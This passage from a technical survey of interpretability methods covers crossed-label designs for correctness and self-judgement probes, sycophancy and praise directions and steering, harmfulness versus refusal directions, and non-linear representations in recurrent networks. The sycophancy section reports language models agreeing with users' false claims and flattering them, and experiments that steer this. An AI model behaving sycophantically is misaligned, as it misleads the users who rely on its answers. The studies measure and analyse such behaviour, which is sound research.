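| Open question, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (beginnings of French opposites) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Each vector was an average over 50 prompts with different words but the same format, so averaging preserved the format along with the task. The concept vector leaves out most of the format information because of which attention heads are used to build it. In a further test, a concept vector from English prompts made the Spanish opposite more likely on Spanish prompts, so it did not encode "English opposite" as a single unit.

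Concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task the prompt already suggests but not to start one. When Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from one format into another, the heads with the largest effects again included those behind function vectors but none of the top five behind concept vectors. They conclude that the heads with the most stable representation of a task are not the ones that drive it. The evidence is good for open questions, where the largest effect of a single head was a 41-point gain in the probability of the right answer. For patches into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was only 1 or 2 points, so the experiment gives little evidence of what drives the task there.

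Function vectors for the same task in different formats could provide the control that the translation experiments lack. These vectors have almost no direction in common, so their average would contain each at half strength and very little shared content. If adding that average still made the model give opposites in both formats, then the fact that an average works would not be good evidence of a shared representation.

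## Crossing two labels: correctness, self-judgement and sycophancy

Mismatched groups, like the Italian book prompts and Chinese lemon prompts in the first section, distort a difference in means, and they are hard to avoid when two properties usually occur together. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for the correctness of a language model's answers and subtracts the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for correct ones. Models tend to endorse their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so the resulting direction may reflect both whether an answer is right and whether the model would endorse it.

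Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, pulls the two properties apart with a crossed design. Every answer gets two labels. One records whether it is correct. The other records the model's self-judgement, which Lu obtains by asking the model whether it believes the answer and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For example, a model that gives 14 × 14 as 197 and then puts 86 per cent on "Yes" has produced a wrong answer that it endorses. The labels divide the answers into four groups, with mean activations A, B, C and D:

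| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

### Two directions from four means

Let o be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Leaving out a constant that every subtraction removes, Lu writes the activation as

h = α·o·v_corr + β·s·v_self + η·o·s·v_int + noise.

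The three vectors are the directions for correctness, self-judgement and their interaction, and α, β and η set their sizes. Putting in the labels gives the four means:

A = αv_corr + βv_self + ηv_int
B = αv_corr − βv_self − ηv_int
C = −αv_corr + βv_self − ηv_int
D = −αv_corr − βv_self + ηv_int.

To find the effect of correctness, compare correct with wrong answers among the endorsed ones, do the same among the rejected ones, and average the two comparisons:

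A − C = 2αv_corr + 2ηv_int
B − D = 2αv_corr − 2ηv_int
W_corr = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)] = 2αv_corr.

The interaction enters the two comparisons with opposite signs and cancels. The same steps for self-judgement give

W_self = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)] = 2βv_self.

Statisticians call such averaged comparisons main effects. The cancellation holds even when the interaction is large, but W_corr may then fit neither the endorsed answers nor the rejected ones, as can happen with any averaged difference.

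Because the labels usually agree, Lu takes the conventional contrast to be the one between correct, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones. It is the sum of the two main effects:

A − D = 2αv_corr + 2βv_self = W_corr + W_self.

### Unequal groups

A researcher who never asks for self-judgements would simply average over all correct answers and all wrong ones. Suppose the model endorses 80 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The average value of s is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for correct answers and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for wrong ones, so

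mean of correct answers = αv_corr + 0.6βv_self + 0.6ηv_int
mean of wrong answers = −αv_corr − 0.4βv_self + 0.4ηv_int
difference = 2αv_corr + βv_self + 0.2ηv_int.

Half of the self-judgement effect has got into a direction that was supposed to hold only correctness, along with a little of the interaction. Collecting more answers won't help, because the proportions stay the same. With endorsement rates p for correct answers and q for wrong ones, the general result is

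2αv_corr + 2(p − q)βv_self + 2(p + q − 1)ηv_int.

Both unwanted terms vanish only if the model endorses half of each kind. Weighting the four groups equally has the same effect, since ½(A + B) − ½(C + D) equals W_corr.

The unwanted terms can be large in practice. In Lu's sample of film questions, OLMo-3-7B endorsed 74 per cent of its correct answers and 23 per cent of its wrong ones, so the plain contrast is 2αv_corr + 1.02βv_self − 0.07ηv_int, which is close to the invented example. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93 per cent of its correct maths answers and 75 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of only 0.36 for the self-judgement term but 1.34 for the interaction.

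Equal weighting makes the estimate noisier when one group is small. Qwen2.5-7B rejected only 168 correct maths answers, but their mean counts as much as the mean of the 2,139 it endorsed.

### When the labels disagree

Lu applied this design to four instruction-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The maths set had 5,549 questions with numerical answers, and the film set had 17,856 records with questions about which actor played a given character. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that produced at least one correct and one wrong answer, drew one of each, and asked the model to judge both. A pair stayed in the sample only if the model assigned at least 70 per cent probability to "Yes" or "No" for each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model has seen the request to judge it.

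The conflict test compares correct answers that the model rejects (group B) with wrong answers that it endorses (group C). A direction that tracks correctness should score group B higher than group C, and one that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse. The test measures the probability that a random answer from the group expected to score higher outscores a random answer from the other group, which would be 50 per cent by guessing.

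The direction given by the plain difference between correct and wrong answers failed this test. Lu built it from one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, it ranked the wrong, endorsed answer first, between 57 and 87 per cent of the time. Although it was built without self-judgement labels, the direction usually followed self-judgement when the two labels disagreed.

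The table gives the results for the two main effects, averaged over the middle to late layers.

| Model | Built on → tested on | Self-judgement direction puts the endorsed answer first (%) | Correctness direction puts the correct answer first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 75 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 67 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 82 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 57 | 43 |
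| Qwen2.5-14B | maths → films | 71 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films → maths | 78 | 22 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths → films | 93 | 17 |
| OLMo-3-7B | films → maths | 78 | 44 |

The self-judgement direction transferred every time, while the correctness direction never did. Lu found the same pattern on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Across 16 combinations, the self-judgement direction scored 54 to 82 per cent and the correctness direction 21 to 49 per cent.

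Lu checked several other explanations for the gap between the two columns. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels never produced as large a gap. The gap remained after adjusting for how probable the model found its own answer and how long the answer was. When Lu compared only answers of similar length, the gap grew from 14 points to 42 for Llama on maths and shrank from 33 to 20 for OLMo, but it never closed. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, Lu also replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, using each letter for each meaning in turn, and found the gap in all 16 cases. Four were uncertain because the models had rejected only 4 or 13 correct answers. The gap reversed only for OLMo on TruthfulQA with directions built on films, where it was −3 points after adjusting for the answer's probability and letter, too small to distinguish from zero.

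### Why balancing the groups was not enough

The scores in the right-hand column are oddly low. A direction with no information about correctness should score about 50 per cent, but most of these scores are well below that. This means the correctness direction favoured the wrong, endorsed answer 56 to 83 per cent of the time, in some cases almost exactly as often as the self-judgement direction did.

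Two directions that overlap would produce this result. Suppose the activations have two numbers and the four means are

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 4) | (1, −2) |
| Wrong | (−1, 2) | (−1, −4) |

Correct minus wrong is (2, 2) in both columns, so there is no interaction and W_corr is exactly right. An answer's score along that direction is the sum of its two numbers, which is 5 for correct and endorsed, −1 for correct and rejected, 1 for wrong and endorsed, and −5 for wrong and rejected. Being correct raises the score by 4, but being endorsed raises it by 6, so a wrong, endorsed answer scores higher than a correct, rejected one.

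Balancing the groups keeps self-judgement out of the subtraction that builds the correctness direction. Self-judgement can still affect a new answer's score along that direction, unless the correctness and self-judgement directions are perpendicular. Lu's regression over all four groups, which compares answers to the same question, fits this account. In every transfer, the score along the correctness direction rose by 0.10 to 0.23 standard deviations per unit of the correctness label and by 0.35 to 0.69 per unit of the self-judgement label.

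The reversal also appeared on new questions from the subject that supplied the directions. The correctness direction scored below 50 per cent in seven of eight cases; the exception was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, at 69 per cent. So the experiments support Lu's main conclusion, that a direction can transfer well between tasks without representing correctness. They are weaker evidence that correctness has no transferable direction. A useful further test would be to remove the component of W_corr that lies along W_self. In the example, this leaves (2, 0), which ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

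Lu reads activations without changing them, so the study can't show whether either direction affects what a model answers or how it judges the answer. No one assigned the labels either. Each model produced its own mixture of right, wrong, endorsed and rejected answers, so anything else that goes with endorsement, such as how familiar or fluent an answer is, will be part of the self-judgement direction.

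### Agreement, correctness and praise

A researcher can assign both labels by writing the replies as well as the questions. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much, and then used the directions to steer. In their simplest examples, a user states a belief about 18 − 12 and asks what the model believes:

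| | Reply gives 6 | Reply gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply repeats the user's answer | genuine agreement | sycophantic agreement |
| Reply differs from the user's answer | correct disagreement | incorrect disagreement |

Praise is a further label, crossed with these. Some replies include a remark such as "You are brilliant", and others include a similar phrase that isn't flattering, such as "That's a passable question". Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't try to separate deserved from undeserved praise, because there is no answer key for it. Instead, they made the user in the prompts a maths professor, so that calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be clearly undeserved. They used nine datasets, one of arithmetic and eight of simple statements about subjects such as cities, translations and sizes. They kept only items where the model clearly preferred the right answer and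 gave it in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples when the user expressed no opinion, so that wrong answers due to ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy.

For each behaviour, they subtracted the mean activation over all other examples from the mean over examples of that behaviour. Only the direction for praise is therefore a main effect, because it compares replies with and without praise. The direction for sycophantic agreement compares a single cell of the table with the other three combined.

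In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a similarity of 0.07 by layer 25, and moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Classification in Llama 3.3 70B followed the same pattern. Classification from early layers identified all but 42 of 20,000 disagreements but labelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine. In late layers, that number fell to 749.

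Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of agreement have distinct representations. The cosine does not require as much as that. Suppose the state has one number for whether the reply agrees, worth a or −a, and another for whether it is correct, worth b or −b. With four groups of equal size, comparing one cell with the other three gives a direction proportional to (a, b) for genuine agreement and (a, −b) for sycophantic agreement. Their cosine is

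(a² − b²) / (a² + b²).

This comes to 0.99 if agreement is 14 times as large as correctness, and is close to zero if the two are about equal. A model could produce the whole pattern with a single agreement feature that never changes and a correctness feature that grows to the same size. Main effects would separate these possibilities because they measure a and b directly.

### Steering one behaviour at a time

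To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues added them to the residual stream one layer at a time. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the intended behaviour changes by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as any other. (For this ratio, they treat changes of less than one point in other behaviours as one point.)

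| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
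| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

The side effects look small, but the design could hardly have revealed large ones between the two kinds of agreement. After the filtering, the unsteered models agree with every true claim, which is half of the prompts, and with almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Turning up a general tendency to agree would also raise sycophantic agreement without changing genuine agreement, which is already at its maximum. Turning it down would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. A single agreement feature would therefore produce much of the pattern in the table.

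A removal test counts against that explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues took the direction for sycophantic agreement and removed its components along the directions for genuine agreement and praise from all nine datasets. Steering with the remainder still selectively increased sycophantic agreement. In a similar test on detection, removing a behaviour's subspace in later layers reduced detection of that behaviour to about chance but left detection of the others intact. In early layers, removing the subspace for either kind of agreement also impaired detection of the other kind.

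Both tests are consistent with an account in which the model has one feature for agreement and one for correctness. If the two directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with agreement as the first coordinate and correctness as the second, removing one leaves the other intact, including its agreement component. The account also predicts selective steering, because adding (1, −1) pushes the model towards agreement and away from the right answer. Both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when it is false, but they oppose each other when it is true, so the reply may not change. The experiments therefore rule out a single agreement axis, but the model could still build both behaviours from "agree" and "be correct" components.

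Harder prompts leave more room for side effects. On 2,451 prompts adapted from TruthfulQA, with no filter for what the model knows, Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims in 49.8 per cent of its replies and correctly agreed with true ones in 6.2 per cent. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered it in both directions at layer 46, much more strongly than before:

| Direction | Steering | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Change in genuine agreement (points) |
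|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | down | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Sycophantic agreement | up | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | down | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement | up | +0.9 | +2.9 |

The last row is the most informative, because genuine agreement rose by almost half of its original rate while sycophantic agreement rose by about a fiftieth. The rows for the sycophantic direction are weaker evidence of a selective effect than they seem. A drop of 4.5 points from 49.8 is a loss of 9 per cent, and the same proportional loss in genuine agreement would be only 0.6 points, not far from the measured 0.2. The paper reports selectivity ratios of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement, but these are just the largest changes in points, because every side effect was below one point and was counted as one.

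They also tested Qwen3-30B on a benchmark of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption, using directions learned from labelled replies to that benchmark. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. The number of times it changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

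The paper's stated limits include covering only three behaviours and only linear directions in the residual stream, and having no natural benchmark to test the praise direction. Praise was also measured differently from agreement, by having the model complete "you are" and classifying the adjective. The separation of praise from agreement is still the clearest result, because it holds at every depth and doesn't depend on how two overlapping cells divide a table.

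### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Crossed labels can also show that two properties are strongest at different positions in a prompt. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They averaged the activations separately for refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. They did this at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds after it. The labels agree in both groups, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, like A − D in the study of correctness.

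Instructions for which the two labels disagree show which label the activations mainly follow. Zhao and colleagues took harmful instructions that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked whether the activations for each were closer to the average for refused harmful instructions or for accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the instruction grouped mainly by harmfulness. Activations at the end of the text added after the instruction grouped by refusal, though in Llama 2 only in later layers.

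The researchers then extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. Steering a harmless request along either direction can make the model refuse, so they needed another test to distinguish the two. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to requests such as how to kill the lights in a room. A model that represents the request as harmful should answer yes, while one that is merely inclined to refuse should answer "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction moved replies towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction still gave "No".

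The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger a refusal. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is also the right answer without steering. As in the translation experiments, changes at two tokens don't establish that one vector holds both properties in separate subspaces.

### Splitting a vector after building it

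All of these designs require knowing in advance which properties to cross. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead start from a broad contrast and try to split it afterwards. They compared 8,192 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with the same number from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The difference between the two sets' mean activations steers a model towards medicine, but the sets also differ in style, vocabulary and the kind of evidence discussed.

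The method has four steps.

1. Match each token's activation from the medical set with the most similar activation from the general set, and subtract. This gives a large collection of small steering vectors instead of a single average.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on those differences. It has only 16 features, with about four active at a time, and rebuilds each difference v as f1·w1 + … + f16·w16, where no weight f is negative. The directions w1 to w16 are the candidate components.
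3. Steer the model with each component and have another language model describe what changed in its replies.
4. Discard components that have nothing to do with medicine, don't match their descriptions or duplicate one another.

Matching similar activations helps cancel what belongs to the word itself and keep what comes from its context. But one general activation can match many medical ones while others go unused, so the average of the small differences may not equal the difference in means. The method therefore doesn't strictly decompose the original vector.

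In Qwen2.5-7B, at three-quarters of its depth, four components remained, described as cell-signalling terms, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases with their complications. The original vector produced a broader mixture, from immune signalling to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. To measure this breadth, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered replies to 128 general instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each, and computed the names' average similarity. The last column shows results with the autoencoder replaced by singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions accounting for most of the differences.

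| Model and depth | Original vector | Components from the autoencoder (number kept) | Components from singular value decomposition (number kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, half | 0.19 | 0.33 (4) | 0.40 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-quarters | 0.21 | 0.33 (4) | 0.45 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, half | 0.18 | 0.46 (2) | 0.55 (5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-quarters | 0.14 | 0.41 (4) | 0.33 (1) |

The components are more consistent than the original vector, and the simpler method does at least as well in three of the four settings. But consistent directions aren't always relevant. The five that singular value decomposition found in the middle of Llama include climate change and neural networks, which have little to do with medicine. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that discarding bad candidates explained part of the improvement, although in most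 settings fewer relevant directions survived and they were less consistent. Language models wrote the descriptions, scored them and named the concepts, with no human labels to check them against. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the split isn't unique, since it depends on the data, the number of features and the autoencoder's starting values.

Splitting a vector afterwards with the autoencoder can find components that nobody thought to label, such as the emphasis on research findings. A crossed design can't do that, but it defines each direction before anyone looks at the results. In the study of correctness, W_self is by construction the effect of the model's own judgement, along with whatever varies with that judgement. A component from the autoencoder has to be interpreted using a description of what it seems to do.

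Neither approach can separate properties that always occur together in the data. If a model endorsed every correct answer and rejected every wrong one, each difference between a correct and a wrong answer would contain 2αv_corr + 2βv_self in the same proportions, and training would not push an autoencoder to split the two terms. The crossed table would have two empty cells, so its main effects would be undefined. The researcher would at least see the empty cells and could try to fill them by writing the missing replies.

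## When concepts are not stored in separate subspaces: a recurrent network

When a search for separate subspaces fails, as it did for some attributes of cities, the network may be storing the concepts in another way. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found one such alternative, a non-linear code, in small recurrent networks and changed single items in it (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

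A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector. The networks in this study use gated recurrent units, which update that vector by the rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t.

Here u_t is a vector of new values computed from the current token and the old state, z_t is a vector of gates between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. A gate near 0 preserves the old value, and a gate near 1 overwrites it.

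The network reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then repeats the tokens in order. While it repeats them, each token it outputs becomes its next input. The state at the end of the sequence must therefore hold all the tokens and their order. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest network repeated 95 per cent of new sequences without error, the next smallest 97 per cent, and the rest practically all of them.

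### A patch that has to assemble the sequence

To build a test, the researchers start with a target sequence and randomly pick some of its positions, such as the first and third. The base has random tokens in those positions, and the source has random tokens in all the others.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | x | d | y | c |
| Source | b | k | a | m |
| Target | b | d | a | c |

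A correct patch has to take the first and third tokens from the source, keep the second and fourth from the base, and leave the network able to output all four. Neither input contains this target sequence, so the patch would fail if it copied the whole state, which would produce the source's sequence, or copied nothing, which would produce the base's. Although there is only one source, the patch must meet the same requirement as a multi-source patch.

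Csordás and colleagues looked for a subspace for each position with a version of DAS that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. When that failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "bd", "da" and "ac". Pairs would be useful to a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing "d" it could retrieve the pair that begins with "d". Changing one token means replacing two pairs, so for this test they changed only one token per patch. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the whole target.

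| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Change of scale (explained below) | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The two largest networks have a separate subspace for each position. Subspaces for pairs work in the network with 256 numbers, and about half the time in the one with 128. Neither kind of subspace works in the two smallest networks.

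As a control, the researchers trained the same networks without feeding their output back to them. Patches on pairs then succeeded 95 per cent of the time in a state of 64 numbers. The search can evidently find subspaces in a state of that size when they exist, so a weak search is unlikely to explain the poorer results with feedback.

### Marking position by scale

The gates suggested another explanation. In the largest network, different coordinates close sharply at different positions, which sets aside some of them for each token. In the network with 64 numbers, all the gates close together and gradually, so each token enters the state more weakly than the one before. The state is then roughly

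h ≈ s_1·E(first token) + s_2·E(second token) + …, with s_1 > s_2 > …

Each token has the same direction, E, at every position, and the scale of that direction marks the token's position. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token that dominates the state, receives that token as input, subtracts it, and outputs the token that now dominates. Csordás and colleagues call these states "onion representations" because the network removes one layer at a time.

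They also built a toy version in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. With just two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the states for sequences of length two are:

| Sequence | State | Second number minus first |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.4, 0) | −1.4 |
| A B | (1, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| B A | (0.4, 1) | 0.6 |
| B B | (0, 1.4) | 1.4 |

The larger number in a state identifies the first token. Once 1 is subtracted from that number, the larger of the two numbers identifies the second token. For (1, 0.4), the first token is A, the subtraction leaves (0, 0.4), and the second token is B.

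Suppose the base is A B, the source is B A, and the target is B B, with its first token from the source and its second from the base. Copying only the first number from the source gives (0.4, 0.4), copying only the second gives (1, 1), and both are ties. Copying both gives B A. A rotation doesn't help either, because whichever directions a patch swaps, the difference between the two numbers stays between −0.6 and 0.6, and the state reads as B B only if the difference is above 1. Both positions use the same directions, so no subspace contains one token without the other.

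Adding a vector of the right length does work. Changing A to B in first position means adding 1·(B − A) = (−1, 1), which turns (1, 0.4) into (0, 1.4), the state for B B. Changing B to A in second position means adding 0.4·(A − B) = (0.4, −0.4), which turns (1, 0.4) into (1.4, 0), the state for A A.

The toy states also pass the four-input test for additivity exactly, since A A − A B − B A + B B is zero. They are a larger case of the first section's example, in which two concepts add but share their only direction. A difference in means between sequences that begin with B and those that begin with A would recover (−1, 1) perfectly. Only reading the second token is non-linear. As the difference in the last column rises, that token goes A, B, A, B, so no single threshold can identify it.

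For the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale for each position j:

h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (E(new token) − E(old token)), where s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

The parameters g, γ, β and b are vectors, so each coordinate can decay at its own rate. This intervention replaced one token correctly in 83 per cent of attempts on the smallest network and 87 per cent on the next. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, reduced accuracy to 21 per cent. Results from probes on the states of 64 numbers also support the explanation. A linear probe recovered 1 per cent of whole sequences, a small non-linear network recovered 4 per cent, and a probe that subtracts one scaled token at a time recovered 97 per cent.

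Changing the scale is closer to steering than to patching, because it requires knowing which token to remove, unlike the subspace patches, and adds learned vectors instead of copying anything from a source run. It also reached 94 per cent in the largest network, where each position has its own subspace. The researchers suggest that the gates there close in order too, so a set of decaying scales can imitate them. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to identify the code, and the case for scale in the small networks also depends on the failed subspace patches, the gates and the probes.

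Codes of this kind suit a network that reads its memory in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They argue that a shortage of space favours such codes. Thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a state of 64 numbers, and language models also fit many features into a comparatively small residual stream. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a pretrained large language model in which a variable of a causal model has a non-linear representation.

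### If the mapping can take any form

One response to the small networks would be to let the search use curved maps as well as rotations. Sutter and colleagues, whose non-linear maps removed the differences between layers in the equality network, show what that costs. The patch works as before, except that any function φ with an inverse can take the place of the rotation. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

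1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The algorithm's variables can be assigned to neurons in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

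The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Every input has its own state, so φ can handle each one separately. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse of φ must map to some state. There are only countably many swaps, while the states that produce any given output form a continuous region, so an unused state with the output that the algorithm predicts is always available. φ then contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than distinct states and a way to reach each output.

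Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random starting weights. They concede that the third assumption may fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the problem of Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm they used had one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm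 almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map φ exists, but training may not find it. In the equality network, even the non-linear map stayed near 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. It could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99 per cent accuracy, but reached no more than 55 per cent on 1.28 million.

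Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A search limited to rotations would miss a code like the one in the small recurrent networks, but with unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm can be matched to a network. There is no principled way to choose a restriction between the two.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a very restricted search can find more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only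 the second".

Méloux and colleagues tested every set of neurons as a possible location for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places. The researchers also started by looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then interpreted those parts. Many parts computed XOR without error, and a single part allowed several consistent interpretations.

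These patches replaced whole neurons, so flexible maps can't be the cause. The task's small size may be partly responsible. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and a wrong explanation can more easily predict the results for all of them. Larger tasks provide more predictions to test, but larger networks also have more places to look for an explanation that fits.

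Méloux and colleagues note that having two good explanations is no problem if an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or allow control over it. Claiming that the network stores two concepts in two particular subspaces requires more than prediction or control. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

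### What the safeguards rule out

Restricting the form of the map before the search rules out the lookup table. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features are linear. Otherwise, they think a map's accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity. The recurrent networks suggest that one could also fix a specific non-linear form. Csordás and colleagues' scale formula is much more restricted than an arbitrary function, and they arrived at it by looking at the gates.

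A linear map can still link concepts that the network represents separately. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, asked whether the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether Pythia-1B continues with a singular or a plural verb, although English has no such rule. Suppose that a state has one number for gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and one for the verb, which is plural if its number is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A linear map can replace these coordinates with the gender number and the verb number minus twice the gender number, which gives (−1, 1) for "man". Copying the first coordinate from "woman" changes this to (1, 1), and converting back gives (1, 3), so patching gender has made the verb plural.

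In this example, a rotation could move the verb number only as far as zero. Similarly, in the experiments, rotations had some effect on the verb, but a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates had a strong effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that rotations can find such false features under stricter conditions. The problem is closely related to the subspace illusion.

Testing on unseen inputs rules out memorised pairings if the new inputs differ from the training inputs in what the map could have memorised. The non-linear maps for the name task worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. The gender map, however, also worked on held-out sentences. A false feature built from two general directions will generalise as well as those directions do.

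Testing the map on untrained networks shows how much of a score it can achieve alone. The non-linear results on the name task are not evidence about the trained models, because the untrained ones did just as well. A low score on an untrained network is less informative, because the gender map relies on directions for gender and verb number that the model presumably acquired in training. A random network might therefore fail the test even if the match in the trained one is false.

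Removing the subspace instead tests whether the network needs it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1 8B for the carried 1 in two-digit sums, which ordinary DAS had failed to find. Their slightly more flexible map found a two-dimensional subspace that appeared to control it. When they deleted that subspace, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Deleting random subspaces gave about the same result. The model hardly depends on those directions when it adds, although other components could have compensated for the loss.

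## Interactions between patches and states the network never produces

The effect of changing one part of a network depends on the state of the rest. For example, other components may compensate when a researcher deletes a subspace. A multi-source patch changes several parts at once, so its effect can differ from the sum of the effects of changing each part alone. It can also put the network in a state that no input produces. Either problem can make a patch misleading, even if each change looks sound on its own.

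### When effects don't add

The interaction between two patches is the effect of making both minus the sum of the effects of making each alone. This is the four-input test for additivity, applied to outputs. Suppose a network's output is 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher starts from a failed run and restores two components to their values in a successful one. If the network needs both components, restoring one alone has no effect and restoring both gives 1, so the interaction is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If either component is enough, restoring one or both gives 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

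The researcher could instead start from the successful run, give the components their values from the failed one, and count the loss. This reverses both signs:

| | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
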